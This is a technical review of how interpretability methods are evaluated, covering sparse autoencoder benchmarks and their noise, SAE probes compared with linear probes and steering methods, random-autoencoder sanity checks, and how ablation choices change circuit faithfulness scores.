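Chanin (2026), who also worked on SAEBench, audited the benchmark more systematically in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* The audit covers five of SAEBench's downstream scores and sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. It leaves out absorption and unlearning. It tests how much a score changes when rerun on the same SAE with a different random seed, how it changes during training, and whether it matches the right answer on artificial data.

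| Score | Variation between reruns | Signal-to-noise ratio | Correlation with known features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared reconstruction error | not reported | 14.2 | no figure reported |
| sae-probes | 0.1–0.2% | 5.4–6.6 | no separate figure |
| Sparse probing | 0.3–1.2% | 2.8–4.2 | 0.48 to 0.87 |
| RAVEL | 0.2% | 2.6 | not testable |
| Automated interpretability | 0.5% | 1.8 | not testable |
| SCR | 3–6% | 1.5–3.9 | −0.64 to 0.65 |
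| TPP | 3–39% | 1.1–3.9 | −0.03 to 0.60 |

The ranges come from different settings, such as the number of latents in a probe or the number deleted. TPP is extremely noisy when researchers delete only a few latents. With ten deleted, a standard Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.025 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.010. By Chanin's formula, the scores of two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by about 0.039 for the difference to be meaningful, which is more than the average score itself.

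For the training test, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs for 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at checkpoints during training. The signal-to-noise ratio in the table is the spread between the four SAEs' scores divided by how much one SAE's score typically changes between consecutive checkpoints. Plain reconstruction error had the highest ratio. The loss after inserting the reconstruction, which is the basis of loss recovered, had a ratio of 8.4.

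TPP declined during training for all four SAEs when 50 or more latents were deleted. SCR declined for both BatchTopK SAEs even when only ten were deleted. Chanin takes these declines as a clear sign that the metrics are bad, since they imply that an SAE gets worse as it trains. The declines don't prove this, because training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and an SAE could improve at both while absorption made it worse at isolating concepts. A valid measure of isolation would then decline too.

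### When the right answer is known

The evidence from artificial data is harder to dismiss. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations by adding together directions from a list of 16,384 known features. Some features tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is. Researchers can train an SAE on these activations and compare its latents with the known features. The MCC score pairs each latent with a feature and averages how closely their directions match. The F1 score measures whether latents activate when their features do, penalising both misses and false alarms.

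Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on these data and recreated sparse probing, SCR and TPP for them. Sparse probing tracked MCC well. With 16 latents, its rank correlation with MCC was 0.49 for detecting a single feature that the SAE had the capacity to learn, and 0.87 for detecting combinations of such features. It tracked F1 less well, with correlations of −0.22 and 0.51 on the same two tasks. It also saturated on the single-feature task, where nearly every trained SAE scored above 99% although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

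SCR's correlation with MCC was 0.65 when ten latents were deleted, −0.15 at 100 and −0.64 at 500. Even at ten, a perfect SAE that Chanin built directly from the known features had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. TPP had essentially no correlation with MCC at ten. It did correlate when more latents were deleted, but the correlation was even stronger when Chanin tested TPP on features that the SAEs were too small to represent, where a good metric should show no relationship. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

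Reconstruction error easily passes the tests of precision, but it may still measure the wrong thing. In a summary, Chanin rates the agreement between reconstruction and the known features as high, but gives no figure. This is hard to reconcile with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's comparison of SAE designs, in which Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, with an F1 of up to 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed best but recovered the features poorly.

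To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more. The other designs reconstructed the activations less well. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed them better but matched the true features worse, which suggests that they were using accidental overlaps between directions. Ranking the SAEs by reconstruction therefore put a worse set of latents first, in a setting where the true features were known.

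These data favour SAEs in some ways, and Matryoshka SAEs in particular. Every feature is a single direction, which may not be true of real models, and Matryoshka SAEs are designed to handle hierarchies like those in the data. The ranking held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the amount of correlation and the depth of the hierarchies.

Sparse probing can miss flaws in an SAE too. Chanin shuffled the dictionary of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that every latent still activated on the same text but contributed the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The sparse probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857 and the automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790, but the RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Probing and labelling depend only on when latents activate, so they can't detect this damage, whereas any measure of reconstruction should. A researcher who wants to steer a model or delete a concept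 needs the directions to be right as well.

### How noise hides a relationship

Noise in a downstream score makes its correlation with loss recovered look weaker than it really is. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation between SAEs that reflects real differences and not chance. If the errors in two scores are independent, they add to the variation in each score but not to the variation that the two have in common, so:

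observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first score × reliability of second score)

Suppose loss recovered has a reliability of 0.95, a downstream score has a reliability of 0.4, and their true correlation is 0.8. The observed correlation would be about 0.8 × √(0.95 × 0.4), or 0.49. Even a perfect correlation would appear as only 0.62. Averaging five independent measurements of the downstream score would raise its reliability to 0.77 and the observed correlation from 0.49 to 0.68.

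These reliabilities are invented because Chanin does not report any, but the signal-to-noise ratios allow a rough estimate. If checkpoint jitter were the only noise, a ratio of s would mean a reliability of s² / (s² + 1). The reliability would then be 0.55 for TPP at its worst setting, 0.76 for automated interpretability and above 0.99 for squared reconstruction error.

Those four SAEs were deliberately very different, and scores are less reliable when the SAEs are similar. Chanin also trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, three times each. The choice of variant explained only 16% of the variation in automated interpretability and 9% in SCR with ten latents deleted. The average rank correlation between the benchmark's scores was only 0.08 among these similar SAEs, compared with 0.44 among the very different ones. Noise may also have weakened the link that Wang and colleagues found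 between interpretability and steering.

Independent noise weakens a correlation but doesn't reverse it, except by chance in a small sample. It could explain why reconstruction looks only weakly related to a downstream score. It is a poor explanation for an absorption rate of 0.05 against 0.49, or for Matching Pursuit's combination of good reconstruction and bad features, which appeared consistently across five training runs at each setting.

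### Which of SAEBench's conclusions survive

The finding that Matryoshka SAEs have better latents despite slightly worse reconstruction still holds, but it has lost some of its original support. SCR and absorption showed the largest differences between designs in SAEBench, and SCR is one of the scores that failed. The Matryoshka advantage also disappeared on SCR in the smaller model, Pythia-160M, so that exception is now hard to interpret. Matryoshka SAEs still score better on RAVEL and sparse probing in Gemma-2-2B, and the artificial data independently support the finding.

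SCR may still have some value as Karvonen and colleagues used it. They deleted 20 latents for their main results, and at that setting SCR still correlated positively with the known features. But SCR fell during training for both BatchTopK SAEs and rose slightly for one of the Matryoshka SAEs, so the size of the gap between the two designs may depend on how long they were trained.

The claim that larger dictionaries isolate concepts less well now has less support. It rested on SCR, TPP and absorption, and only absorption remains, which Chanin did not audit. Chanin's repeated measurements of two Gemma Scope SAEs add a little evidence. The one with 65,000 latents scored 0.852 on sparse probing with five latents, and the one with 16,000 scored 0.871. On sae-probes their scores were closer, at 0.800 and 0.806. The larger SAE seems slightly worse, but this is a single pair, and the two may differ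 in sparsity as well as size.

Karvonen and colleagues' broadest conclusion is that reconstruction does not reliably indicate downstream performance. This holds for choosing between good designs. Cases where reconstruction disagrees with SCR or TPP should no longer count as evidence for it, since the SCR or TPP scores may have been wrong. ReLU SAEs did poorly on absorption and RAVEL as well as on loss recovered, which suggests that reconstruction can still identify a clearly inferior design.

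Karvonen and colleagues also found it hard to tell most of the other designs apart by their downstream scores, although the designs differed clearly in loss recovered at low L0. SAEBench's results don't show whether the gains in reconstruction had no practical value or a benefit too small for such noisy scores to detect.

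## Do high-scoring autoencoders beat simpler methods, including on shifted data?

SAEBench compares autoencoders with one another, so even its best design could be worse than using no autoencoder. The usual alternative for detecting a concept is a linear probe. Researchers collect texts with and without the concept, record the model's activations on them, and fit a weighted sum of each activation's entries, often by logistic regression, to separate the two groups.

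An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't add information, and any advantage must come from how they arrange the information already there. If one latent represents the concept, a probe restricted to a few latents is less likely to fit accidental patterns. That should help most when there are few labelled examples or some of the labels are wrong.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The same datasets are behind sae-probes, the most reliable downstream score in Chanin's audit. They used Gemma-2-9B and SAEs from Gemma Scope. For each task, they took the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and ran logistic regression on them. The competing probes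 applied logistic regression and four other standard methods to the raw activations. They scored each probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

Trying many SAEs and reporting the best one would favour SAEs by luck alone. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether adding SAE probes helps someone who already has the five ordinary methods. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and evaluated it on test data. With plenty of training data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes made the average test result slightly worse. Adding them gave no meaningful average improvement with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up only 5% of the data. SAE probes also showed no benefit over logistic regression when up to half the training labels were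 wrong.

These SAEs should have been among the better ones at reconstruction, because Kantamneni and colleagues used the highest available L0 at each dictionary size, and a higher L0 generally raises loss recovered. They chose it because it gave the best probes. They also used a smaller model to compare eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The follow-up post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* notes that newer designs reconstruct activations and preserve the model's loss better at the same sparsity. Probing results rose slightly with the newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant.

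The conclusion depended on how much work went into the baselines. In an earlier post, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels had argued that probing might be a real use for SAEs, but they reversed this conclusion after improving the ordinary probes. Anthropic researchers had also reported a positive result, using each latent's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% after they trained an ordinary probe that could also draw on the whole text.

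### Shifted data

Kantamneni and colleagues also trained probes on eight tasks and tested them on altered inputs, such as translated prompts or names with changed spellings. SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences. A single latent, labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English and 0.64 on French. It was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one, so its label predicted its behaviour on the original data but not on the translations.

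Irrelevant latents explained only a little of the drop in AUC caused by the shift. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight latents by relevance and kept only the top one. This raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for the "living room" task and by 0.052 for another, both much less than the shift had lowered it.

In a more practical test in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect whether a user's request to Gemma 2 9B was harmful. Some training prompts contained jailbreaks, wordings meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Others turned a harmful request into a harmless one, for instance by asking how many words it contained. The shifted test set had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that were not in the training data.

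A linear probe scored 1.0 on held-out prompts similar to the training data and 0.999 on shifted ones. A probe on a single SAE latent could not fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents was nearly perfect on the familiar prompts but distinctly worse on the shifted ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the SAE probe to do better than the linear probe on shifted prompts, because a probe with few inputs should be less likely to overfit the training set. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

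They also trained a probe on the SAE's whole reconstruction, which tests more directly what we can infer from a reconstruction score. Its AUC was lower than that of a probe on the original activations by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on shifted prompts, a gap about 27 times as large. On the shifted set, the share of pairs ranked the wrong way round therefore rose from about 0.1% to about 5%. After the extra training on chat data, the gaps were 0.0024 and 0.039. So a reconstruction can look almost lossless for a task on one kind of data and be noticeably worse on another. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that SAEs discard relevant information. It's also possible that the information survived in a form that the probe didn't learn to use because the training prompts didn't require it.

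The task may have been badly suited to SAEs. "Harmful intent" might not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no small set of latents for it. Smith and colleagues became less sure that an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on shifted data. They also used SAE latents to clean up their data after noticing that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and this cleanup probably helped the linear probe. But they wanted to detect harmful intent, and a method that can't isolate it is less useful for that, whatever the reason. They decided to give SAE research a lower priority because of this result and similar ones elsewhere.

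Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, argues in *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* that earlier evaluations may have understated the value of SAEs because they mostly used clean labels and little distribution shift. That description fits many benchmark tasks, but Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately corrupted labels, and both groups tested shifted data. Still, eight tasks and one safety problem are a small sample of the ways data can change.

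Better dictionaries might close the gap. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied artificial data in which some concepts appear together only at test time. For example, training data might contain concepts A and B together, and B and C together, but never A and C. SAEs did badly at identifying the active concepts in the new combinations. The cause could have been the dictionary, or the encoder, which guesses the active latents in a single step. To find out, Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the encoder with an algorithm that searches for the best sparse combination separately for each input. This did not close the gap when they used the SAE's own dictionary, but recovery was nearly perfect when they used the true one, so the main problem was the directions the SAE had learned.

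Their argument also implies that linear probes have limits. If a model represents a million concepts with 100 active at a time, theory suggests that a nonlinear method could recover them from about 920 dimensions, while a linear one would need about 20,000. A typical model has about 4,096. On activations from real models, the search algorithm with a learned dictionary beat TopK SAEs on all eight Gemma-2-2B probing datasets, and it beat probes on raw activations in the much smaller Pythia-70M. These results support the use of sparse dictionaries, but not the SAE encoders commonly used with them.

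### Steering

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for both detecting concepts and steering a model towards them. They took 500 concepts per setting from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents and had a language model write examples with each concept. One simple baseline, difference in means, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as the direction for detection and steering. For steering, they used the same kind of score as Wang and colleagues, from 0 to 2. The figures below are averages over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models.

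| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (trains a small set of added weights) | not applicable | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts only | 0.914 | not applicable |

Choosing the latent with labelled examples made detection much better, though only about as good as counting words, and made steering slightly worse. The linear probe was excellent at detection but worse than the SAE at steering. A direction that separates texts with a concept from texts without it may therefore have little effect on what the model writes, and ranking these methods by any single detection score would have given the wrong order for steering.

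Prompting is a hard baseline to beat because developers train these models to follow instructions. Difference in means lacks that advantage and still beat the SAE. Wu and colleagues concede that the SAE did poorly partly because its automatic labels often describe particular words and miss broader concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up on the labels in *Steering LLMs?*, using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they looked for a tag that matched the posts on which it was active. They removed latents with little direct effect on the output, kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag from each site, and tuned the steering strength for each pair. On several sites, steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Steering still scored below prompting,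 which also improved with the simpler labels.

This success seems to conflict with AxBench, where using labelled data to choose latents did not help. The difference may be that Wu and colleagues started from fixed concepts and had to find a latent for each, while Jørgensen and Hansen could drop any concept without a good match. The LoRA scores also came from the original AxBench concepts, not from the Stack Exchange tags. The result shows that SAEs contain some latents that steer well and that researchers can use labelled data to find them, but not that an SAE can steer a model towards any concept a user chooses.

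The score that identified these latents measured how well each latent's activity matched human tags. Filtering for effects on the output helped only modestly. SAEs with few active latents did about as well as those with many, whereas Wang and colleagues had found that interpretability and steering were most strongly linked in the sparsest SAEs. Since having more active latents (a higher L0) usually improves reconstruction, the similar performance also suggests that better reconstruction was not what made steering work, although Jørgensen and Hansen did not test that directly.

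Other work suggests that how well steering works depends on properties of the individual latents. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives each latent an input score, for how well the text that activates it matches the words its direction promotes, and an output score, for how much using it shifts the model's text towards those words. Latents with high output scores steered the model much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even if they looked relevant. Similarly, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that simply choosing the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer towards it.

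An output score requires running the model. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested a predictor that takes less compute, based on how closely a latent's direction is surrounded by others in the dictionary. It partly predicted how hard they had to push a latent to get a fixed effect, with rank correlations of up to 0.546 in absolute value. In Qwen3-8B, it predicted whether a latent could steer at all, but not how the responsive latents compared with each other, and it worked less well in deep layers. A whole-SAE score such as loss recovered can't distinguish between latents, because it gives one number for the whole dictionary.

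### Trained and random autoencoders

One way to check a score is to apply it to a method that should fail. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs in which one part kept its random starting values. If such an SAE scores as well as a fully trained one, a high score is no evidence that training found real features. Only the amount by which the fully trained SAE outscores the partly random one counts as evidence. For the same reason, Barez and colleagues subtract what people could predict without an explanation.

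In one version, the latents' directions stayed random and the SAE learned only when to activate them. In another, the patterns that activate each latent stayed random and the SAE learned the thresholds and directions. In a third, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting directions. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents in Gemma-2-2B.

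| Score | Fully trained | Random directions | Random activation patterns | Directions kept near start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.852 | 0.570 | 0.475 | 0.785 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.638 | 0.659 |
| Probing with five latents | 0.849 | 0.797 | 0.731 | 0.723 |
| RAVEL | 0.720 | 0.554 | 0.641 | 0.728 |

Across all the models and layers in Korznikov and colleagues' table, trained SAEs were significantly better than the random versions in 30 of 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing with one latent and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the random versions match fully trained SAEs. With only three training runs per version, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons is also poor evidence that the two versions are equal.

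A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with another direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The near-random latents in this version could therefore learn a good deal about real features, which may be why they did so well on RAVEL and on automated interpretability (0.88, against 0.90 for the trained SAE). Requiring a cosine of at least 0.95 lowered the scores only a little further, to 0.637 for probing and 0.681 for RAVEL, so a small amount of learning seems to be enough to score well.

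For probing, the fairest comparison is with random activation patterns, because probing depends only on when latents activate. The version with random patterns scored 0.638, and the trained SAE scored 0.72. Guessing gives 0.5, so the random version achieved 62% of the trained SAE's improvement over chance. With over 70,000 latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by accident. The trained SAE's score is therefore some evidence that it learned concepts, but much weaker evidence than it appears.

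Near-ties between trained SAEs and random baselines on RAVEL also need careful interpretation. The RAVEL score averages success at changing one fact and at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, trained SAEs scored 0.51 and versions with random directions or activation patterns scored 0.49. The trained SAEs' edits hardly worked there, so the random baselines could come close without working either.

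Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs had the same reconstruction score, explaining 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true features while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them.

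The results in their appendix are more favourable to reconstruction. They trained the same four designs at two levels of sparsity on SynthSAEBench, the artificial data from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. Ranking the resulting eight SAEs by variance explained gave almost the same order as ranking them by feature recovery, with only one pair swapped (rank correlation 0.98). But a high score didn't show that an SAE had recovered the features well. The worst SAE still explained 77% of the variance, although the average cosine between each true feature and its closest latent was only 0.31. Even the ranking may not carry over to other training settings, since Matryoshka SAEs recovered features worst in this experiment but best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own.

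### Discovering unknown concepts

Detection and steering both start with a concept someone has already named. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. A linear probe needs labelled examples of a concept, but an SAE produces a long list of candidate concepts without labels, and researchers can then search that list for the ones that matter.

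One of their examples is a study of what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected latents that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting did, and human raters found them more helpful. The SAE in this study helped to explain readers' behaviour, but other examples concern models. In one, researchers used latents to compare two versions of the OLMo 2 language model and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts.

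An unreliable latent does less harm in this kind of work. Once researchers have used a latent to form the hypothesis that headlines about protest get more clicks, they can label the headlines directly and test it without the SAE. A detector or steering method keeps using the latent, so the latent's errors affect every result.

A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* accepts that the probing results matter little to anyone who wanted SAEs only for discovery, but sees them as evidence against the hope that SAEs would be more broadly useful. Peng and colleagues don't rule out that SAEs could succeed with known concepts, and they acknowledge the view that tasks such as steering matter more.

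Claims that SAEs help discover flaws in data also need to be tested against simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences and used it to spot errors in a well-known grammar dataset. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the dataset's labels. The latent did considerably better than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, but logistic regression could also reveal that the labels were faulty. In another dataset, a latent that responds to punctuation showed that AI-written texts ended in a full stop more often than human ones, which was an accidental clue to their origin. The researchers reached the same conclusion by applying an ordinary probe to 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it responded most strongly. Smith and colleagues still found SAEs convenient for this, and doubted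 that they would have noticed the problem with questions in their own data with linear probes alone.

When an SAE is used for discovery, its coverage matters more than its average accuracy. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, SAEs recovered almost only the most common features, because frequent features contribute most to reconstruction. An SAE could therefore explain most of the variance and still have no latent for the rare behaviour an auditor hopes to find.

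## How much does a circuit's faithfulness score depend on the ablation?

For loss recovered, the ablation matters only through the baseline. It matters more for a circuit's faithfulness, because researchers also ablate everything outside the circuit to get the output they score. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, use a common formula:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

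Here m measures performance on the task, usually as the logit difference. m(G) is its value for the intact model, m(C) is its value with only the circuit left working, and m(∅) is its value with every component ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and a score of 1, or 100%, means it matches the intact model on m.

Wang and colleagues' 87% for the IOI circuit comes from a simpler formula:

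logit difference recovered = (circuit's logit difference / intact model's logit difference) × 100

This is the first formula with m(∅) set to zero. That is reasonable if the replacement activations come from sentences about unrelated people, since a fully ablated model should then rate Mary and John about equally, but less so if they come from sentences where the right answer is John. For example, if the intact model's logit difference is 3.5, the fully ablated model's is −3.5 and the circuit's is 0, the simpler formula gives 0% and the first one gives 50%.

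Both formulas can give scores above 100% or below zero. Some heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the name that the name movers copy. Suppose the helpful heads add 5 to the logit difference and these opposing heads subtract 1.5, leaving 3.5. A circuit with only the helpful heads would score 5 / 3.5, or 143%. In the simpler formula, a negative score means that the circuit prefers the wrong name. In the first formula, it means that the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model.

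A circuit that scores 143% is as far from the intact model as one that scores 57%, but it looks much better if higher scores are treated as better. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two measures, both averaged over circuits of many sizes. The first rises with faithfulness without limit, which suits researchers looking for the parts that help with a task. The second, the distance from 100% in either direction, is more relevant to predicting what the model will do. Even at 100%, the circuit's outputs might differ from the model's for every token except the two names.

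### Six choices

Miller and colleagues list six choices researchers must make before calculating a score. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all the same choices.

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Whole layers, attention heads and MLPs, single neurons, or SAE latents |
| Component | Nodes (a head's whole output), edges (what one head passes to another), or branches (a full path from input to output) |
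| Replacement value | Zero, an average, the activation from another prompt, or an activation corrupted by random noise |
| Token positions | Every position, or only those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Start from a normal prompt and remove information, or start from an altered prompt and restore it |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it (the complement) |

The choice between ablating nodes and ablating edges matters when a circuit includes two heads but not the connection between them. If researchers ablate only the nodes outside the circuit, that connection keeps working, so they test a larger circuit than the one they described. Ablating the edges outside the circuit removes the connection.

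The last two choices combine into four tests. Researchers can start from a normal prompt and ablate either the circuit, which should destroy performance, or its complement, which should preserve it. They can also start from an altered prompt, such as one about Gary and Nora, and copy the normal prompt's activations into either the circuit, which should restore performance, or the complement, which should not.

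Faithfulness can mean that a circuit preserves performance when researchers ablate the edges outside it, or that it restores performance when they insert its activations from the normal prompt into a run on an altered prompt. In the first test, information about the normal prompt can reach the output only through the circuit. In the second, that information can also travel along connections outside the circuit, so a circuit with a missing connection could pass the second test and fail the first.

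Ablating the circuit and ablating the complement can also lead to conflicting conclusions about a single head. Niels and Iván, two participants in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, give a toy example in which a task needs node A and either B₁ or B₂, and B₂ is inactive unless B₁ fails. The circuit made of A and B₁ is perfectly faithful, and it fails without B₁. Yet ablating B₁ in the full model changes nothing, because B₂ takes over.

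For this reason some researchers report a second score. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the normalised formula with mean ablation and adds a completeness score, which applies the same formula after ablating the circuit itself. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness score of 0. In the toy example, ablating A and B₁ would leave B₂ working, so the completeness score could reveal that the circuit was missing something.

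### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues got their 87% by ablating nodes outside the circuit at particular token positions. They used averages over about seven prompts per sentence template. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with other choices:

| Change | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well above 100% at the specified positions |
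| Resample instead of using averages | Lower, but the difference is statistically significant only for nodes |
| Ablate at every token position | Consistently lower |
| Average over more prompts | Steadily higher |
| Take each prompt's percentage first, then average | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at specified positions, so the first row most closely matches their claim. It is also the row where the circuit clearly overshoots, so anyone who ran the circuit as described to predict GPT-2's behaviour would usually overestimate how strongly GPT-2 prefers the right name.

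The average also hides large differences between prompts. With the same ablation, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores that extreme can occur when the intact model barely prefers either name. If its logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. Predictions of the model's answer are also most likely to be wrong on these near-ties.

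When denominators are small, it also matters whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the intact model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are both 2. The model's mean is 2.5 and the circuit's is 2, so the ratio of the means is 80%, which makes the circuit look too weak. The ratios for the two prompts are 50% and 200%, so the circuit matches the model on neither. The mean of these ratios is 125%, which makes the circuit look too strong.

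If the circuit's logit differences were 1 and 4 instead, the ratio of the means would be exactly 100%, although the circuit would be wrong by 3 on each prompt. The average absolute error, in which opposite errors can't cancel, is 1.5 for the first circuit and 3 for the second. Both circuits still give the higher logit to the same name as the model on both prompts, so either would predict the model's choice correctly but its confidence poorly. An average faithfulness score measures neither directly. Miller and colleagues encourage researchers to evaluate circuits in the worst case as well as on average.

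### When the correct circuit depends on the ablation

To see whether one of these methods was right, Miller and colleagues tested them on models whose circuits they already knew. They built the models with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One of the models reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the share of earlier characters that are "x".

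The model has an attention head that reads directly from the input. It uses this connection only to get each character's position, which is the same for every string. If researchers resample the connection's activation from another string, the positional information is preserved and the model still works, so the connection doesn't need to be in the circuit. Setting the activation to zero deletes that information and makes the model fail, so under this ablation the circuit must include the connection. Even when the program is completely known, the correct circuit depends on which ablation researchers choose.

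A good method for finding circuits can look bad if the correct circuit is defined using a different ablation from the one the method uses. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues tested three circuit-finding algorithms on compiled models. They counted an edge as correct if the model needed it under zero ablation, but their algorithms used resampling or approximations to it. None fully recovered the circuits defined this way. Miller and colleagues then counted an edge as correct if the model needed it under resampling, and changed two of the algorithms to work on edges instead of nodes. With these changes, all three recovered the circuits perfectly.

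Constants can cause the same problem in other networks. Niels and Iván describe a network in which one node performs a task by itself and two others always output −1 and +1, which cancel out. If a circuit contains the first node and the +1 node but leaves out the −1 node, resampling the missing node changes nothing, because its value is always −1. But zeroing it leaves the +1 uncancelled, which ruins the output.

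Mueller and colleagues found a similar mismatch in real models. They scored every circuit by resampling from prompts paired with the originals, and circuits found with this same ablation generally scored best. For IOI in GPT-2 small, one search method found circuits whose faithfulness differed from 100% by an average of 0.03 when it used paired prompts, 0.29 when it used averages and 0.30 when it used optimal ablation, described below. They expected this result because the search with paired prompts used the same ablation as the test.

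### An unreliable score or an unstated question?

One response to these results is that faithfulness scores are unreliable. If a score can go from 87% to well over 100% because of details many readers would skip, it can't support the claim that a circuit accounts for 87% of a behaviour. The other is that researchers who use different ablations are asking different questions, and that a score has a clear meaning once they state their question.

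Miller and colleagues mostly favour the second view. They recommend zero ablation if the IOI circuit should include whatever the model uses to predict that a name comes next, and mean ablation if the aim is to explain how the model picks the name, taking that prediction as given. The prompts used for the average also matter, since averaging over ordinary web text, unlike averaging over IOI-like sentences, would mostly lose the information that a name comes next. Similarly, Mueller and colleagues point out that if the paired prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the correct name over a random name.

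This view works well for the replacement value, the direction and the set. Researchers have less freedom with nodes, edges and token positions, because the test should match the circuit they described. Some of the variation in scores also doesn't correspond to a useful question. For example, researchers have no reason to care about faithfulness relative to an average over exactly seven prompts. If a score changes when they add prompts to that average, it contains measurement error, which they can reduce by using more prompts.

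Asking a more precise question can sometimes remove most of the dependence on the replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for the IOI circuit's backup heads, which take over when the main heads fail. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone gave an AUC between 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with averages. Ablating the main heads first, then measuring how much more each candidate matters, gave an AUC between 0.941 and 0.974 for all four replacement values tested. The first method did badly because a backup head contributes little while the main heads are working, whichever replacement value is used.

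Other results are harder to explain as a difference in questions. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) finds circuits by taking replacement activations from altered prompts, then tests some of those circuits with mean ablation. On a task about completing Python documentation, accuracy fell to 0.00 for circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B but remained at 0.92 for a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B. One possible reason is that an altered prompt shares most of its words with the original, so its activations can supply details about the original that the circuit needs and that averaging would blur. Alternatively, replacing so many activations with averages at once may disrupt the model. The paper's results fit a pattern in which circuits become more sensitive to the type of ablation as researchers ablate more edges.

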